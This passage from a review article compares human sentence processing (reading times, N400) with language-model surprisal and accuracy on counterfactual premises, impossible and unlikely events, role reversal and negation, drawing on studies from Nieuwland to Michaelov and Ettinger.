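$$c_i = b_i + e_i$$

so *b* is part of both measures. If the shift has nothing to do with *b*, the correlation is

$$\text{corr}(b, c) = \frac{\sigma_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_e^2}}$$

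where σ is the standard deviation across items. When the shifts vary as much as the starting preferences, this comes to 0.71, well inside the range that Li and colleagues found. The sign is also a problem, because a high *b* means that *carrots* was already fairly likely for ordinary cats, which is a sign of weak knowledge rather than strong.

In an earlier version of the study, Li and colleagues correlated *b* with whether the model chose correctly after the false premise. That has the same weakness, since a smaller shift is enough to change the model's choice on an item that starts close to a tie. A better test would measure knowledge with a separate sentence, such as "Cats like to eat", and correlate the result with the shift *e*.

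They attribute the supposed effect to exposure. A fact that appears often in training text probably also appears often in suppositions, so a model may have memorised what people say when they suppose it false. Later work on false statements gives this little support. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". Seventeen of the models kept to the real capital more when the country's name was more common in ordinary text. In some others, including the largest, frequency made no difference. Larger models also kept to the stored answer more often overall. Some small models followed the false statement only because they had no stored answer. GPT-2, for example, could not name the author of any book in the test even without a false statement.

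According to *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025), models recalled facts well in English, French, Swahili and Turkish but made more errors in those languages when following false contexts. For example, one small model read that Li Wei lives in Russia and Sergey lives in China. Asked who lives in Russia, it answered that neither does, because Li Wei is a Chinese name.

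These tests differ slightly from the cat sentences. A flat statement that London is the capital of Poland may be a mistake or a lie, so a model has some reason to ignore it, whereas *if* clearly marks a supposition. The tests don't refute the exposure hypothesis, but the observation it was meant to explain is doubtful.

### A peanut in love

A story can also set up an unreal world. In 2006, Nieuwland and Van Berkum gave Dutch participants 60 short stories in which objects behave like people. In one, a woman sees a singing, dancing peanut that has just met a girl. The story ends by calling the peanut either *in love* or *salted*. *Salted* would normally suit a peanut better, but after this story, *in love* produced the smaller N400. The usual explanation is that readers build a situation model, a mental representation of the scene, in which this peanut has feelings.

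Michaelov, Coulson and Bergen (2023), in *Can Peanuts Fall in Love with Distributional Semantics?*, tested whether the statistics of words would be enough to produce this result. They gave six Dutch language models the original stories, cut off before the critical word, and also the final sentence alone. They looked for two effects:

- reduction: the story shrinks the advantage that *salted* has in the sentence alone
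- reversal: after the story, *in love* has the lower surprisal

All six models favoured *salted* in the sentence alone, and the story weakened that preference in all of them. Only two, both Dutch versions of GPT-2, reversed the preference, as people do. For the other four, the two words were about equally surprising after the story. The models differed in size, training text and vocabulary, so Michaelov and colleagues don't conclude that one design is better than another.

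They then tried something much simpler than a language model. A word vector is a list of numbers that summarises which other words a word tends to appear with. They averaged the vectors of all the words before the critical word and measured how far the critical word's vector *w* was from that average *m*:

$$\text{distance} = 1 - \frac{w \cdot m}{\lVert w \rVert\,\lVert m \rVert}$$

This calculation ignores word order and grammar, so it can't represent who is in love with whom. Yet all three sets of vectors showed the reduction, and two showed the reversal, because words such as *singing*, *crazy* and *cute* are closer to *in love* than to *salted*. As Michaelov and colleagues argue, the peanut result is therefore weaker evidence for situation models than psychologists had assumed.

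But association can't explain every such result in people. In the sentences about dogs with gills, association worked against the premise, yet readers' N400 responses still followed the premise. The peanut stories are an easy test for a language model because association and understanding lead to the same word.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2023), in *When Language Models Fall in Love*, translated the stories into English and gave them to ten models, from the smallest GPT-2 to LLaMA with 30 billion parameters. All ten showed the reversal on average, and the larger ones favoured the story's adjective more than 90% of the time.

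They also repeated two experiments that show how quickly people adapt. In one, a nurse comforts either a sailor or an oar after a boating accident. People showed a large N400 at the first mention of the oar, but by the third mention they responded to *oar* no more strongly than to *sailor*. The models' surprisal for *oar* also dropped steeply, but the difference from *sailor* had disappeared by the third mention only in the largest models. Even in those models, the drop may have little to do with adapting to a story about a living oar, because language models readily repeat words that have already appeared.

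The other experiment, from Boudewyn and colleagues, avoids this problem by using a new word each time. Either a lucky fellow or a lucky peanut has a big *smile* and is then *amazed* at winning the jackpot. In the peanut version, people's N400 dropped sharply from *smile* to *amazed*. The models' surprisal dropped only slightly, and in every model it was still reliably higher for the peanut than for the fellow. The difference was smaller in the larger models.

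Hanna and colleagues also wrote 10,000 fragments with a single cue, such as "The chair spoke and began to", to minimize the role of association. They used relative entropy, which Levy uses to measure the work of updating expectations, to compare each model's next-word probabilities with those after "The chair began to" and after a human version such as "The woman began to". In all ten models, adding the verb moved the predictions closer to those for a human. The most likely next word after "The kilt commented and started to" was *walk*. But after "The telephone sighed and began to", it was *ring*, so one odd verb did not always outweigh the association between telephones and ringing. These fragments also do not fully exclude association, since a verb such as *spoke* could raise the probability of human actions whatever its subject.

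The results differ when models are asked for ratings. *Animate, or Inanimate, That is the Question for Large Language Models* (2024) describes prompting large models to rate how surprising each adjective was, with and without the story. The story lowered the ratings more for adjectives that suit objects, such as *salted*, than for those that suit people.

### Readers and models on the same material

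The table lists the main results side by side. It can only show whether models and people differ in the direction of an effect, because percentages of items can't be compared directly with milliseconds or microvolts.

| Material | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian cats, *carrots* or *fish* | Slow on *carrots* at first; a few words later, more trouble with *fish* | GPT-3 prefers the *carrots*-type word in about 70% of items, the others in 34% to 67% |
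| *If* or *because*, then a return to the facts | After *because*, the wrong word adds 121 ms; after *if*, people only look back more often | *If* or *because* changes GPT-3's choice in 7 of 24 items and GPT-2's in none |
| Peanut, *in love* or *salted* | Smaller N400 for *in love* | Lower surprisal for *in love* in two of six Dutch models; same pattern in all ten English ones |
| Oar in place of a sailor | No difference by the third mention | No difference by the third mention in the largest models only |
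| Amazed peanut | Sharp drop in N400 from the first odd word to the second | Slight drop in surprisal; a difference remains in all ten models |

For the sentences about vegetarian cats, how well the models match people depends on the human measure. The vegetarian premise didn't affect readers' first-pass times on *carrots* in the first reading experiment, but it did affect the choices of every model except BERT. Readers later had more trouble with *fish* than with *carrots*, and only GPT-3 clearly preferred the *carrots*-type word on both sets of items. The premise influenced the other models, apart from BERT, more than it influenced readers at first but less than it influenced them later.

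Comparing GPT-2 with people is harder when the passages return to the facts, because the eye-movement and N400 results differ. GPT-2's results are similar for *if* and *because*. This is very different from the eye movements of people reading the umbrella passages, but it roughly matches the N400 results for the passages about David's glasses.

Models and human readers differ more clearly when association favours the wrong word. The smaller models mostly followed the association, both for real cats after "In reality" and for the pets, but the readers of Nieuwland and Martin's moon-landing sentences did not. Those sentences would test a language model better than the cats or the peanut, because a model that relied on association would pick *America* and get the item wrong.

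### Later models

In most tests since 2023, models have answered questions about a text that contradicts known facts. None of the tests below repeats the pets experiment, so they don't show whether a current model's word probabilities distinguish *if the pets were* from *because the pets are*.

Recent models usually accept a false fact when they only have to look it up. Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, changed facts about countries, clubs and players in a football database and asked 214 questions about the original and altered versions. When the answer was in a single row, GPT-5.4-Mini did equally well on both. When it had to connect several tables, its accuracy was 10 points lower on the altered version, and when it also had to put events in order or compare them, 19 points lower. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's accuracy on the hardest questions fell only 5 points, from 94.6%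 to 89.2%. Wang and Liu found that many of the explanations given with changed answers referred to the real world instead of the table. They had asked for short answers without step-by-step reasoning, so the differences might be smaller for a model that reasons first.

Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025), in *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, found a similar drop in accuracy on logic problems. Eleven models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, were right 72% of the time when the conclusion agreed with known facts and 58% when it didn't, although they were instructed to use only the premises. The gap didn't widen when the problems required longer chains of reasoning, which seems to conflict with Wang and Liu's result. The results may differ because Joishy and colleagues only lengthened a chain of *if–then* statements, while Wang and Liu's harder questions required new operations.

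The type of logic mattered more than the length. The gap was small for simple *if–then* arguments but exceeded 30 points for two types that involve negation. Counterfactual premises also involve an implicit negation, since "if the pets were vegetarians" implies that they are not. The pets experiment may therefore have exposed the same weakness. Asking the model first whether the conclusion was true in reality, and then whether it followed, halved the average gap to 7 points.

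A model can answer wrongly without falling back on a stored fact. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) replaced the names, numbers and dates in 100 Wikipedia introductions with invented ones and kept the questions otherwise the same. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 95.7% to 92.3% correct, which nearly doubled its errors. But when the nine models got a reasoning question wrong in the invented version, they gave the answer from the real article only 1% to 3% of the time. This doesn't contradict what Wang and Liu found with real names, because invented names give a model few stored facts to fall back on. The models that Tighidet and colleagues tested on partly altered documents were least accurate when about half the details were real. A counterfactual sentence is a similar mixture, because it changes one fact about cats and keeps other facts the same.

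Longer answers give models more chances to drift from a counterfactual premise back to real-world facts. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, asked six models 220 open questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. The score combined the share of causal steps that an answer properly supported with a checklist for each question. GPT-5.5 scored highest with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1. Among answers that scored below 60, the share that drifted from the premise was 14.5% for GPT-5.5, 30.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35% to 39% for the other four. Missing causal steps were more common than drift in every model. The study has no human answers for comparison, and GPT-5.4 did the grading, so the results are more useful for identifying types of error than for judging how far these models are from people.

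Models can also rely too heavily on a text. In a study that *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) summarises, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% on questions it had to answer from stored knowledge, but 33.7% when a plausible text contradicted that knowledge. The smaller models behaved similarly with "In reality, families feed cats with", where the right answer also depended on ignoring something in the text. *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge* (2024) likewise reports that models answered questions about invented people and places almost perfectly but struggled with hypothetical statements. Michaelov and colleagues found in 2025 that word association still affects how models handle impossible events.

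How far a model follows a false statement also depends heavily on details that shouldn't matter. Fouilhé and colleagues found that a fluent passage built around the false capital made all 31 models more likely to accept it. In one 2.8-billion-parameter model, putting an unrelated paragraph about plant cells between the statement and the question raised acceptance from 29% to 93%, but similar filler lowered acceptance in some other models. In another model, replacing the question with an unfinished sentence that began "Of course, the capital of" changed its reliance on the stored answer by 95 points. Because such details can change results this much, a score from one sentence frame, such as "Families would feed cats with", is weak evidence of how a model handles false premises in general.

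## Testing models on impossible and unlikely events

The premise about vegetarian cats gives readers a reason to accept an odd event. Most odd sentences have no such premise, so readers must judge from general knowledge whether the event is unlikely or impossible. In Rayner and colleagues' carrot sentences, impossible events slowed readers sooner than unlikely ones. The basic test for a language model is whether it assigns the impossible event a lower probability than the unlikely one.

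### Possibility, typicality and association

The sentence "The cure for the disease was discovered by the" can end in *doctor*, *patient*, *guest*, *medication* or *stamp*. With *doctor*, the sentence describes a possible and typical event, and the word is associated with *cure* and *disease*. None of this is true of *stamp*. If a model gives *doctor* a higher probability than *stamp*, it may have learned that stamps can't discover anything, that doctors often discover cures, or only that *doctor* tends to appear near *disease*.

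Other pairs of endings help distinguish these explanations. Comparing *doctor* with *patient* mainly tests typicality, because both endings are possible and both are associated with the sentence. Comparing *patient* with *medication* tests possibility when both words are associated with the sentence. The hardest comparison is between *guest* and *medication*, where the impossible word is more strongly associated with the sentence than the possible one.

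Possibility and typicality can't be separated completely, because an event that never happens can't be typical. People also find a patient discovering a cure more plausible than a medication discovering one.

### Impossible events were easier for models than unlikely ones

The main earlier evidence is *Event knowledge in large language models*, by Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022). They tested five open models, from BERT to the 30-billion-parameter MPT, on pairs such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". A model was correct if it gave the normal sentence the higher score. Most pairs contain the same words in a different order, so a model can't choose correctly just by favouring common or related words. For comparison, people rated each sentence's plausibility from 1 to 7, and the researchers compared the average ratings within each pair.

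| Normal and odd versions | Number of pairs | Odd event is | People correct | Models correct, average (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher bought the laptop / The laptop bought the teacher | 128 | mostly impossible | 100% | 96% (93–98) |
| The actor won the award / battle | 395 | unlikely | 99% | 89% (86–93) |
| The cop is arresting the criminal / The criminal is arresting the cop | 38 | unlikely | 100% | 85% (79–89) |
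| The nanny tutored the boy / The boy tutored the nanny | 129 | unlikely | 95% | 78% (74–84) |

The models nearly always favoured a possible event over an impossible one, but they were less reliable when the odd event was only unlikely. One explanation is that the unlikely events were less odd. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's ratings of the two versions differed by 0.78 for the laptop pairs but only 0.38 for the nanny pairs. The police pairs are a better comparison with the laptop pairs because their ratings differed by almost as much (0.76), and the models still did worse on them. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, though, because there were just 38 pairs.

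People scored 100% on the laptop pairs partly because the researchers excluded anyone whose ratings didn't separate the normal and odd versions of those sentences by at least one point. They didn't apply this filter to the police pairs, where people also scored 100%, so people can recognise an event as odd even when it is possible.

Models may not need much knowledge of the world to score highly on impossible events. Verbs limit which nouns they normally go with, and linguists call these limits selectional restrictions. For example, the buyer in a sentence with *buy* is normally a person or an organisation. An older program that stores which nouns usually fill each role of a verb got 90% of the laptop pairs right, but did no better than chance on the nanny pairs. Kauf and colleagues suggest also testing sentences such as "The man was killed twice", which is impossible even though a man is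 the right kind of thing to be killed.

Their results also show why researchers should compare probabilities within pairs. People's ratings of the normal and odd versions of sentences like the laptop example had a correlation of −0.29. The models' scores for the two versions had a correlation between 0.57 and 0.95, depending on the model and type of sentence, because both versions contain the same words and the words largely determined the score. Replacing the words with near-synonyms, as in "The instructor purchased the computer", hardly changed people's ratings (the correlation was 0.90), but the corresponding correlation for the models' scores was only 0.27 to 0.56. A model can therefore assign a higher probability to a sentence that describes an impossible event in common words than to one that describes an ordinary event in rare words.

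### When the impossible word has the stronger association

In these pairs the better sentence was always a typical one. In 2025, Michaelov and colleagues tested whether models can tell an impossible event from a possible but unlikely one. They used the cure sentences and others like them, such as one in which an *explorer* or a *brake* gives a car a parking ticket. They describe their sample as 35 base models, but their published English scores cover 40. The table shows the average percentage of pairs in which those 40 models gave the possible event the higher probability, with the lowest and highest scores in brackets.

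| Possible ending | Against *medication* (associated) | Against *stamp* (not associated) |
|---|---|---|
| *doctor* (typical, associated) | 93% (86–98) | 99% (95–100) |
| *patient* (unlikely, associated) | 75% (69–79) | 95% (87–99) |
| *guest* (unlikely, not associated) | 32% (17–43) | 78% (68–85) |

Models favoured the possible event about three-quarters of the time when both words, or neither, were associated with the sentence, so they don't rely on association alone. But when the impossible word was more strongly associated with the sentence, as with *guest* and *medication*, they favoured the impossible event in about two-thirds of pairs. Every model favoured the possible event in fewer than half of these pairs. The best, a small version of BLOOM, did so in 43%, which could be due to chance, while Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters did so in only 17%.

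The same English scores confirm that models reject unlikely events less reliably than impossible ones. The models preferred *doctor* to the unlikely *patient* in 83% of pairs and to the impossible *medication* in 93%.

The 25 models tested in Mandarin did even worse at recognising impossible events. A typical sentence says that a student solved a maths problem. In the unlikely version the student *hung* it, and in the impossible versions the student *baffled* or *restrained* it. The models favoured the unlikely event over the *baffled* type in 34% of pairs, close to the English result. They favoured it over the *restrained* type, where neither verb was associated with the sentence, in only 55%, barely above chance. But the Mandarin set has only 57 pairs, and its original designers did not report checking how plausible people found the sentences. Some of its impossible events become normal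 if the two nouns are swapped, since a maths problem can baffle a student. People may miss this kind of anomaly too.

### Frequency and the size of the model

Associated words may also be more common words, so Michaelov and colleagues ran a regression on the English answers. It predicts the probability *p* that a model chooses the possible event from three properties of each critical word:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 A_{\text{pos}} + \beta_2 A_{\text{imp}} + \beta_3 T_{\text{pos}} + \beta_4 T_{\text{imp}} + \beta_5 F_{\text{pos}} + \beta_6 F_{\text{imp}}$$

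*A* is the word's association with the sentence, which a program estimates from word use in a body of text. *T* is typicality, taken from people's plausibility ratings, and *F* is word frequency. The labels "pos" and "imp" mark the possible and impossible words. The full analysis also includes random intercepts and slopes for each model and sentence.

All six measures affected the models' performance, which was better when the possible word was more associated, typical or frequent, and worse when the impossible word was. To test each measure, the researchers compared how well the regression fitted the answers with and without it. Removing a frequency measure worsened the fit most (chi-squared values of 394 and 303), followed by association (176 and 198) and typicality (129 and 127). These values indicate how strong the evidence for each effect is, not how large the effect is. Still, frequency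 deserves more attention than the study suggests by describing it as a possible confound. Association has its own effect, but the 32% for *guest* against *medication* probably doesn't measure that effect alone.

The regression can't show whether possibility matters beyond plausibility. Every pair contains one possible and one impossible event, so this contrast is the same across pairs. The plausibility ratings also already reflect possibility, because people rated impossible events lower.

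Larger models might have less of this problem, so the researchers tested Pythia, a family of ten models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's developers saved copies of each model at many points during training. The table compares the smallest model with the second largest, before training and after training on nearly 300 billion tokens.

| Possible against impossible ending | 14 million, untrained | 14 million, trained | 6.9 billion, untrained | 6.9 billion, trained |
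|---|---|---|---|---|
| *doctor* against *stamp* | 42% | 76% | 42% | 99% |
| *doctor* against *medication* | 45% | 61% | 45% | 93% |
| *guest* against *stamp* | 41% | 56% | 47% | 75% |
| *guest* against *medication* | 45% | 30% | 47% | 28% |

Size and training helped in every comparison except *guest* against *medication*, where training made both models worse and the larger one ended up no better than the smaller. Untrained models scored below 50% even on *doctor* against *stamp*, probably because they give every token a similar probability, so a word split into more tokens gets a lower score.

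Michaelov and colleagues warn that the problem may get worse as training data grows. The Pythia scores give this only limited support. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the score for *guest* against *medication* fell from 47% to 29% in the first 8,000 training steps, then varied between 28% and 38% for the remaining 135,000. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters still scored only 31%, despite having about fifty times as much training text as Pythia. The largest model in the study had 14 billion parameters, so the results don't show what happens in much larger ones.

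### People also respond to association

Human brains respond to association in anomalous sentences too. One experiment used a passage about a man who lost control of his mountain bike and hit a tree. It ended with "It's a good thing he was wearing his" and one of three words: *helmet*, *dirt* or *table*. When people completed such passages themselves, they never supplied words like *dirt* or *table*. Yet *dirt*, which is related to mountain biking, produced a smaller N400 than *table*. Psycholinguists call this a related anomaly effect.

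Michaelov and Bergen (2022), in *Collateral facilitation in humans and language models*, tested eight models on the sentences from this experiment and two others. In the other two, the related anomalous word was related to the expected ending instead of the event. For example, after "Meg will go to the park to walk her", people expect *dog*, and the anomalous words were *tail*, which is related to *dog*, and *tyre*, which is not. The related word had reliably lower surprisal than the unrelated one in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and experiment, with BERT on one of the three sets as the only exception.

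Some psychologists explain the human effect by a separate process that activates related words, whether or not they fit the sentence. Michaelov and Bergen argue that prediction could be enough, since models trained only to predict words show the same effect. A system that learns to expect *dog* may also raise its expectation of *tail* because the words have much in common. Michaelov and Bergen acknowledge that people may still have a separate process, since the results show only that the effect doesn't require one.

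The models' response to *medication* is therefore partly humanlike. But the N400 experiments compared two anomalous words, while the cure sentences compare an anomalous word with a possible one. Researchers would need to measure N400 responses to *guest* and *medication* in the same sentence to find out whether people make the same error. People rate the possible events as more plausible, but they may still find *medication* briefly easier to process before rejecting it.

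### Some events are worse than impossible

Events can be called impossible for different reasons. Baking a cake inside a freezer breaks a law of nature, but a story could describe a world where it works. Baking a cake inside a sigh is hard even to imagine. In *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) call this second kind of event inconceivable and test whether people and language models distinguish it from impossible events like the first.

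The researchers wrote 70 sets of phrases with four endings each. In one experiment, 149 people labelled each phrase as probable, improbable, impossible or nonsense, with "nonsense" standing for inconceivable. In another, 50 people used an unnumbered slider to rate how likely someone was to do what the phrase described. The researchers recorded the slider's position from 0 to 100.

| Example: baking a cake inside... | Intended category | People who chose that label | Average likelihood rating |
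|---|---|---|---|
| an oven | probable | 96% | 92.2 |
| an airfryer | improbable | 55% | 45.6 |
| a freezer | impossible | 63% | 5.0 |
| a sigh | inconceivable | 83% | 4.2 |

People usually labelled impossible and inconceivable events differently, but rated them equally unlikely. The two may differ in kind. The mind may reject a sigh as a place to bake a cake, much as a computer program for square roots can't process the word "dog". Alternatively, they may differ only in degree, with inconceivable events having even lower probabilities than impossible ones.

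The equal ratings seem to support a difference in kind, but the slider was poorly suited to detecting a difference in degree. Chances of one in a million and one in a trillion are both practically zero on the slider, although their surprisals would be about 20 and 40 bits. Hu and colleagues suggest that people might agree on finer differences if asked to rank the events.

Surprisal separated the categories in all five neural language models tested, from the smallest GPT-2 to Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. In every model, average surprisal rose from probable to improbable, then to impossible and inconceivable. Word frequency can't explain the high surprisal of the inconceivable endings, because they were more common in a large text collection than the others. A program that predicts words by counting exact sequences in 2.6 trillion tokens did not reliably separate the four categories,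 so the neural models must have generalised beyond the sequences in their training text.

Surprisal also predicted people's likelihood ratings across the whole set, but not within the two lowest categories, where surprisal varied widely and nearly all the ratings were close to zero.

These models separated improbable from impossible events better than the cure sentences would suggest, but the test was easier. People placed the improbable events near the middle of the scale and labelled 36% of them probable, whereas a guest discovering a cure is very unusual. The endings also weren't matched for word association. Counting exact sequences doesn't rule out association, because a model can learn that two words are related from many different sentences.

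Most impossible events in the earlier tests belong in the inconceivable category. A stamp discovering a cure and a laptop buying a teacher both violate a requirement of the verb, as does baking a cake in a sigh. This makes the models' errors with *medication* more surprising, because such events should be the easiest to reject.

### Should a word's probability reflect possibility?

A sentence can be improbable for reasons other than the event it describes, such as the word order in "a glass of water cold". The sentences that Leivada and colleagues used to study grammar also allow a comparison of impossible and odd events, because people could drink "cold tears" but not "cold laptops". After accounting for word frequency and length, impossible endings like "laptops" had higher surprisal on average than odd ones like "tears" in all eight models. These included Olmo 3.1 with 32 billion parameters,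 which is more recent than the models in the other tests. But the values for individual sentences overlapped heavily, so surprisal alone does not reliably indicate that an event is impossible.

One way to see why is to split the probability of a sentence into two parts:

$$P(\text{sentence}) \approx P(\text{someone mentions the event}) \times P(\text{these words} \mid \text{the event})$$

The second part explains why rare words and unusual phrasing lower the probability of a sentence about an ordinary event. The first part depends on what people choose to write about, and they leave out what everyone knows and report what is unusual. Kauf and colleagues suggest that this reporting bias makes likely and unlikely events hard to separate, because unlikely events appear too often in text. Impossible events seldom appear, so the bias affects them less. Models can still learn typicality despite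 the bias, since all five neural models that Hu and colleagues tested gave probable events lower surprisal than improbable ones.

Fiction and figurative language complicate these tests further. After "The wizard plucked a scale from his fire-breathing", *dragon* is an excellent prediction even though dragons don't exist. Kauf and colleagues argue that a model restricted to plausible events would be a worse model of language, because people use language to imagine things as well as to report them.

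This argument works less well for the cure sentences, which contain no wizard and no story. Hardly anyone would write that a guest or a medication had discovered a cure, so both sentences are too rare to count reliably. A good predictor of text would presumably rank *guest* above *medication*, but it's difficult to prove that a model with the opposite ranking is wrong about which is more common in text. It is much easier to show that the ranking is wrong as a judgement about the world.

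Michaelov and colleagues care about that judgement because people may use language models in unusual situations, including in medicine, where confusing the impossible with the unlikely could do harm. Their results are a good reason not to use raw sentence probabilities to judge whether an event is possible. They don't show whether the same models would answer wrongly if asked whether a medication can discover a cure.

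### Possibility inside the model

A model could contain information about possibility that its word probabilities don't reflect. Researchers look for this information with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the lists of numbers that a model's layers use to represent each token. Kauf and colleagues trained probes to separate normal from odd sentences. In later layers, the probes separated possible from impossible events about as well as the method allowed, but they were generally less accurate at separating likely from unlikely ones. A probe trained on impossible events also lost accuracy when tested on unlikely ones, so the model seems to represent the two kinds of anomaly in partly different ways.

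Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, used a simpler probe. They ran pairs of sentences from two categories, such as possible and impossible, through a model and recorded the numbers at the final full stop. They subtracted the list for the impossible sentence from the list for the possible one, then averaged the differences over all *n* pairs:

$$\bar{v} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(r_i^{\text{pos}} - r_i^{\text{imp}}\right)$$

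Averaging removes much of what is specific to cakes or drinks and keeps what the pairs have in common. To classify a new pair, the researchers multiplied each sentence's list *r* by this average, number by number, and added up the products. They classified the sentence with the larger total as the possible one.

They calculated these averages from the *Shades of Zero* phrases and applied them to other sets of sentences. One set included pairs like *guest* and *medication*, such as "The scientific research was funded by the" followed by *traveler* or *microscope*. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, this method matched or beat sentence probability at separating every pair of categories they tested. The advantage remained on pairs designed to mislead the model. These models included the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, which had the lowest score on *guest* against *medication*. The method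 was less accurate in smaller models, where sentence probability was better at separating probable from inconceivable events.

The timing of the two measures may explain much of the difference. A model computes the probability of *medication* from the words before it, and the word's strong association with *cure* and *disease* can raise that probability. The probe uses the model's activity at the full stop, after the model has processed the whole sentence, including *medication*. The probe can therefore detect that an event is impossible even when the model gave a fairly high probability to the word that makes it so.

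A probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. Lepori and colleagues offer preliminary evidence that it does, because they could influence the text a model generated by using these averages to change its internal activity. They also found that people disagreed more when labeling sentences that fell between two categories in the model's internal activity.

The distinction between improbable and impossible events was the last to appear during training, both in these probes and in the surprisal of an earlier OLMo model that Hu and colleagues tested. Young children also have trouble with it, often calling improbable events impossible. The distinction between impossible and inconceivable events appeared earlier in both OLMo models, and Hu and colleagues propose testing whether children learn the two distinctions in the same order.

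## Testing models where people also miss the anomaly

People miss some anomalies, at least for the first half-second. The N400 to the odd word stays small, although the same readers would reject the sentence if asked about it. People miss a few anomalies even when they stop to judge the sentence. When the first response and the considered judgement differ, a model's word probabilities can't match both, so a researcher has to decide what counts as a good result.

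### Who served whom

Psycholinguists call it a role reversal when two nouns swap roles, as when "which customer the waitress had served" becomes "which waitress the customer had served". In sentences like these, the reversal lowers the verb's average cloze probability by 23 percentage points but hardly changes the N400.

The first response does depend on which nouns are present. If *readers* replaces *illustrator* in "which illustrator the author had hired", the N400 to *hired* grows. The response also depends on how closely the noun and verb are associated. *The role of syntactic and semantic cues in preventing temporary illusions* (Stone and Rabovsky, 2025) describes an experiment by Kim and Osterhout in which *devouring* produced a small N400 after "the hearty meal was" but a large one after "the dusty tabletops were". Neither a meal nor a tabletop can devour anything, but meals are associated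 with devouring.

A short delay before the verb can change the result. A Mandarin experiment by Chow and colleagues used a sentence in which a thief arrests a cop. The verb produced a small N400 when it came right after the nouns and a larger one when *that evening* separated it from them. In Japanese, presenting the words more slowly was enough to produce a larger N400.

Stone and Rabovsky tested 74 German readers to find out whether any delay before the verb would make the N400 sensitive to reversed roles. One of their sentences was about which guest a moderator had invited, and in the reversed version the guest had invited the moderator. They put either nothing before the verb, a neutral word such as *additionally*, or a related phrase such as *to the panel show*. After the neutral word, the N400 differed between the normal and reversed sentences. The related phrase helped less, though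 it also gave readers extra time. They suggest that grammar and knowledge of typical events favor different readings, and that the related phrase strengthens the wrong one. The benefit of the neutral word grew during the session, so practice may have contributed.

Lee (2025), in *Context-Driven Expectations in Real-Time Sentence Processing*, places the error later, when readers have to fit a new word into a context that gave them only weak expectations. On this account, the expectations themselves are mostly sound. If that is right, surprisal may be the wrong thing to compare with the N400 here, because it reflects only the probability a model gave the word before it arrived.

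The brain may still detect an anomaly when the N400 is small. In the original report of the effect, the verb in "For breakfast the eggs would eat" produced a small N400 and then a later positive wave, the P600. Comparing a model's results with the N400 alone leaves out this later response.

### Negation

In 1983 Fischler and colleagues found that readers' early response seemed to ignore the word *not*. *Bird* produced a smaller N400 than *tree* both after "A robin is a", where it makes the sentence true, and after "A robin is not a", where it makes the sentence false.

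But people seldom have a reason to say that a robin is not a tree. Nieuwland and Kuperberg (2008) used negations that someone might plausibly say, such as that most smokers don't find quitting very easy. With these sentences, the N400 was larger when the sentence was false. Readers can therefore process *not* quickly when there is a reason to say it.

### BERT on Ettinger's test sets

Ettinger turned three experiments of this kind into tests for language models:

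- CPRAG-102 tests commonsense inference, with 34 passages like the one about lipstick and three endings for each.
- ROLE-88 tests role reversal, with 88 sentences in 44 pairs.
- NEG-136 tests negation, with 72 items like the one about robins and 64 from Nieuwland and Kuperberg's experiment.

The results below are for two sizes of BERT. The negation rows cover only the robin items.

| Test | BERT base | BERT large |
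|---|---|---|
| Commonsense: expected word among the top five guesses | 53% | 53% |
| Commonsense: expected word more probable than both wrong ones | 74% | 79% |
| The same, by a margin above 0.01 | 44% | 59% |
| Roles: expected verb among the top five guesses | 27% | 38% |
| Roles: verb more probable in the right order | 75% | 86% |
| The same, by a margin above 0.01 | 32% | 43% |
| Negation: true ending preferred without *not* | 100% | 100% |
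| Negation: true ending preferred with *not* | 0% | 0% |

The commonsense errors often fitted the last sentence but not the one before it. In one passage, Pablo wants to cut lumber for shelves and asks to borrow something from a neighbour. BERT large's top guesses were *car*, *house*, *room*, *truck* and *apartment*. The models did use some of the earlier context, because shuffling the words of the first sentence lowered the top-five score from 53% to between 36% and 39%.

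In the role sentences, *served* was the first guess in both orders. Yet BERT large gave it a probability 0.6 higher in the right order, so the model was using the order of the nouns but lacked a better candidate for what a customer might do to a waitress. The 0.01 margin also penalizes sentences with many possible verbs. A verb with a probability of 0.009 can never pass, even if it is a hundred times less probable in the wrong order. A difference in surprisal would be a fairer measure for such verbs.

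On the negated robin sentences, BERT base and BERT large both preferred the false ending every time. With natural negations, BERT base preferred the true ending in 88% of cases and BERT large in 100%, though these percentages seem to rest on only eight sentences each. With negations that Nieuwland and Kuperberg had designed to be less natural, both models again preferred the false ending every time. Ettinger thinks the models probably did better on the natural sentences because similar statements are more frequent in the training text, not because of naturalness itself.

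These scores count the answer people give on reflection as correct. Ettinger explicitly did not set out to test whether models process language as people do. If the goal were to model the N400, BERT's failure on the robin sentences would count in its favor, because it matches what Fischler and colleagues found in people, and its partial success with role reversal would count against it.

### Larger versions of the sets

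Ettinger's sets are too small to rank good models. Shivagunde and colleagues estimated that the role set had a 26% chance of revealing a real difference between the two best models. The chance was 1% for the negation set, on which several models had perfect scores.

BERT large included the expected verb among its top five guesses for 38% of sentences in the earlier role set and 22% in the larger one. For RoBERTa large, the share fell from 56% to 26%. People also found many of the new role sentences hard to complete as intended, so these drops don't show that the earlier scores overstated the models' ability.

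One set of scores looks like the result of a technical fault. *Life after BERT* (2022) reports that, on the original sets, the smallest GPT-2 never had the right category among its top five guesses for sentences like "A robin is a". On the larger template set, its top five included the right category 48% of the time. The sentences are so similar that a difference in scoring is a more likely cause than a difference in knowledge.

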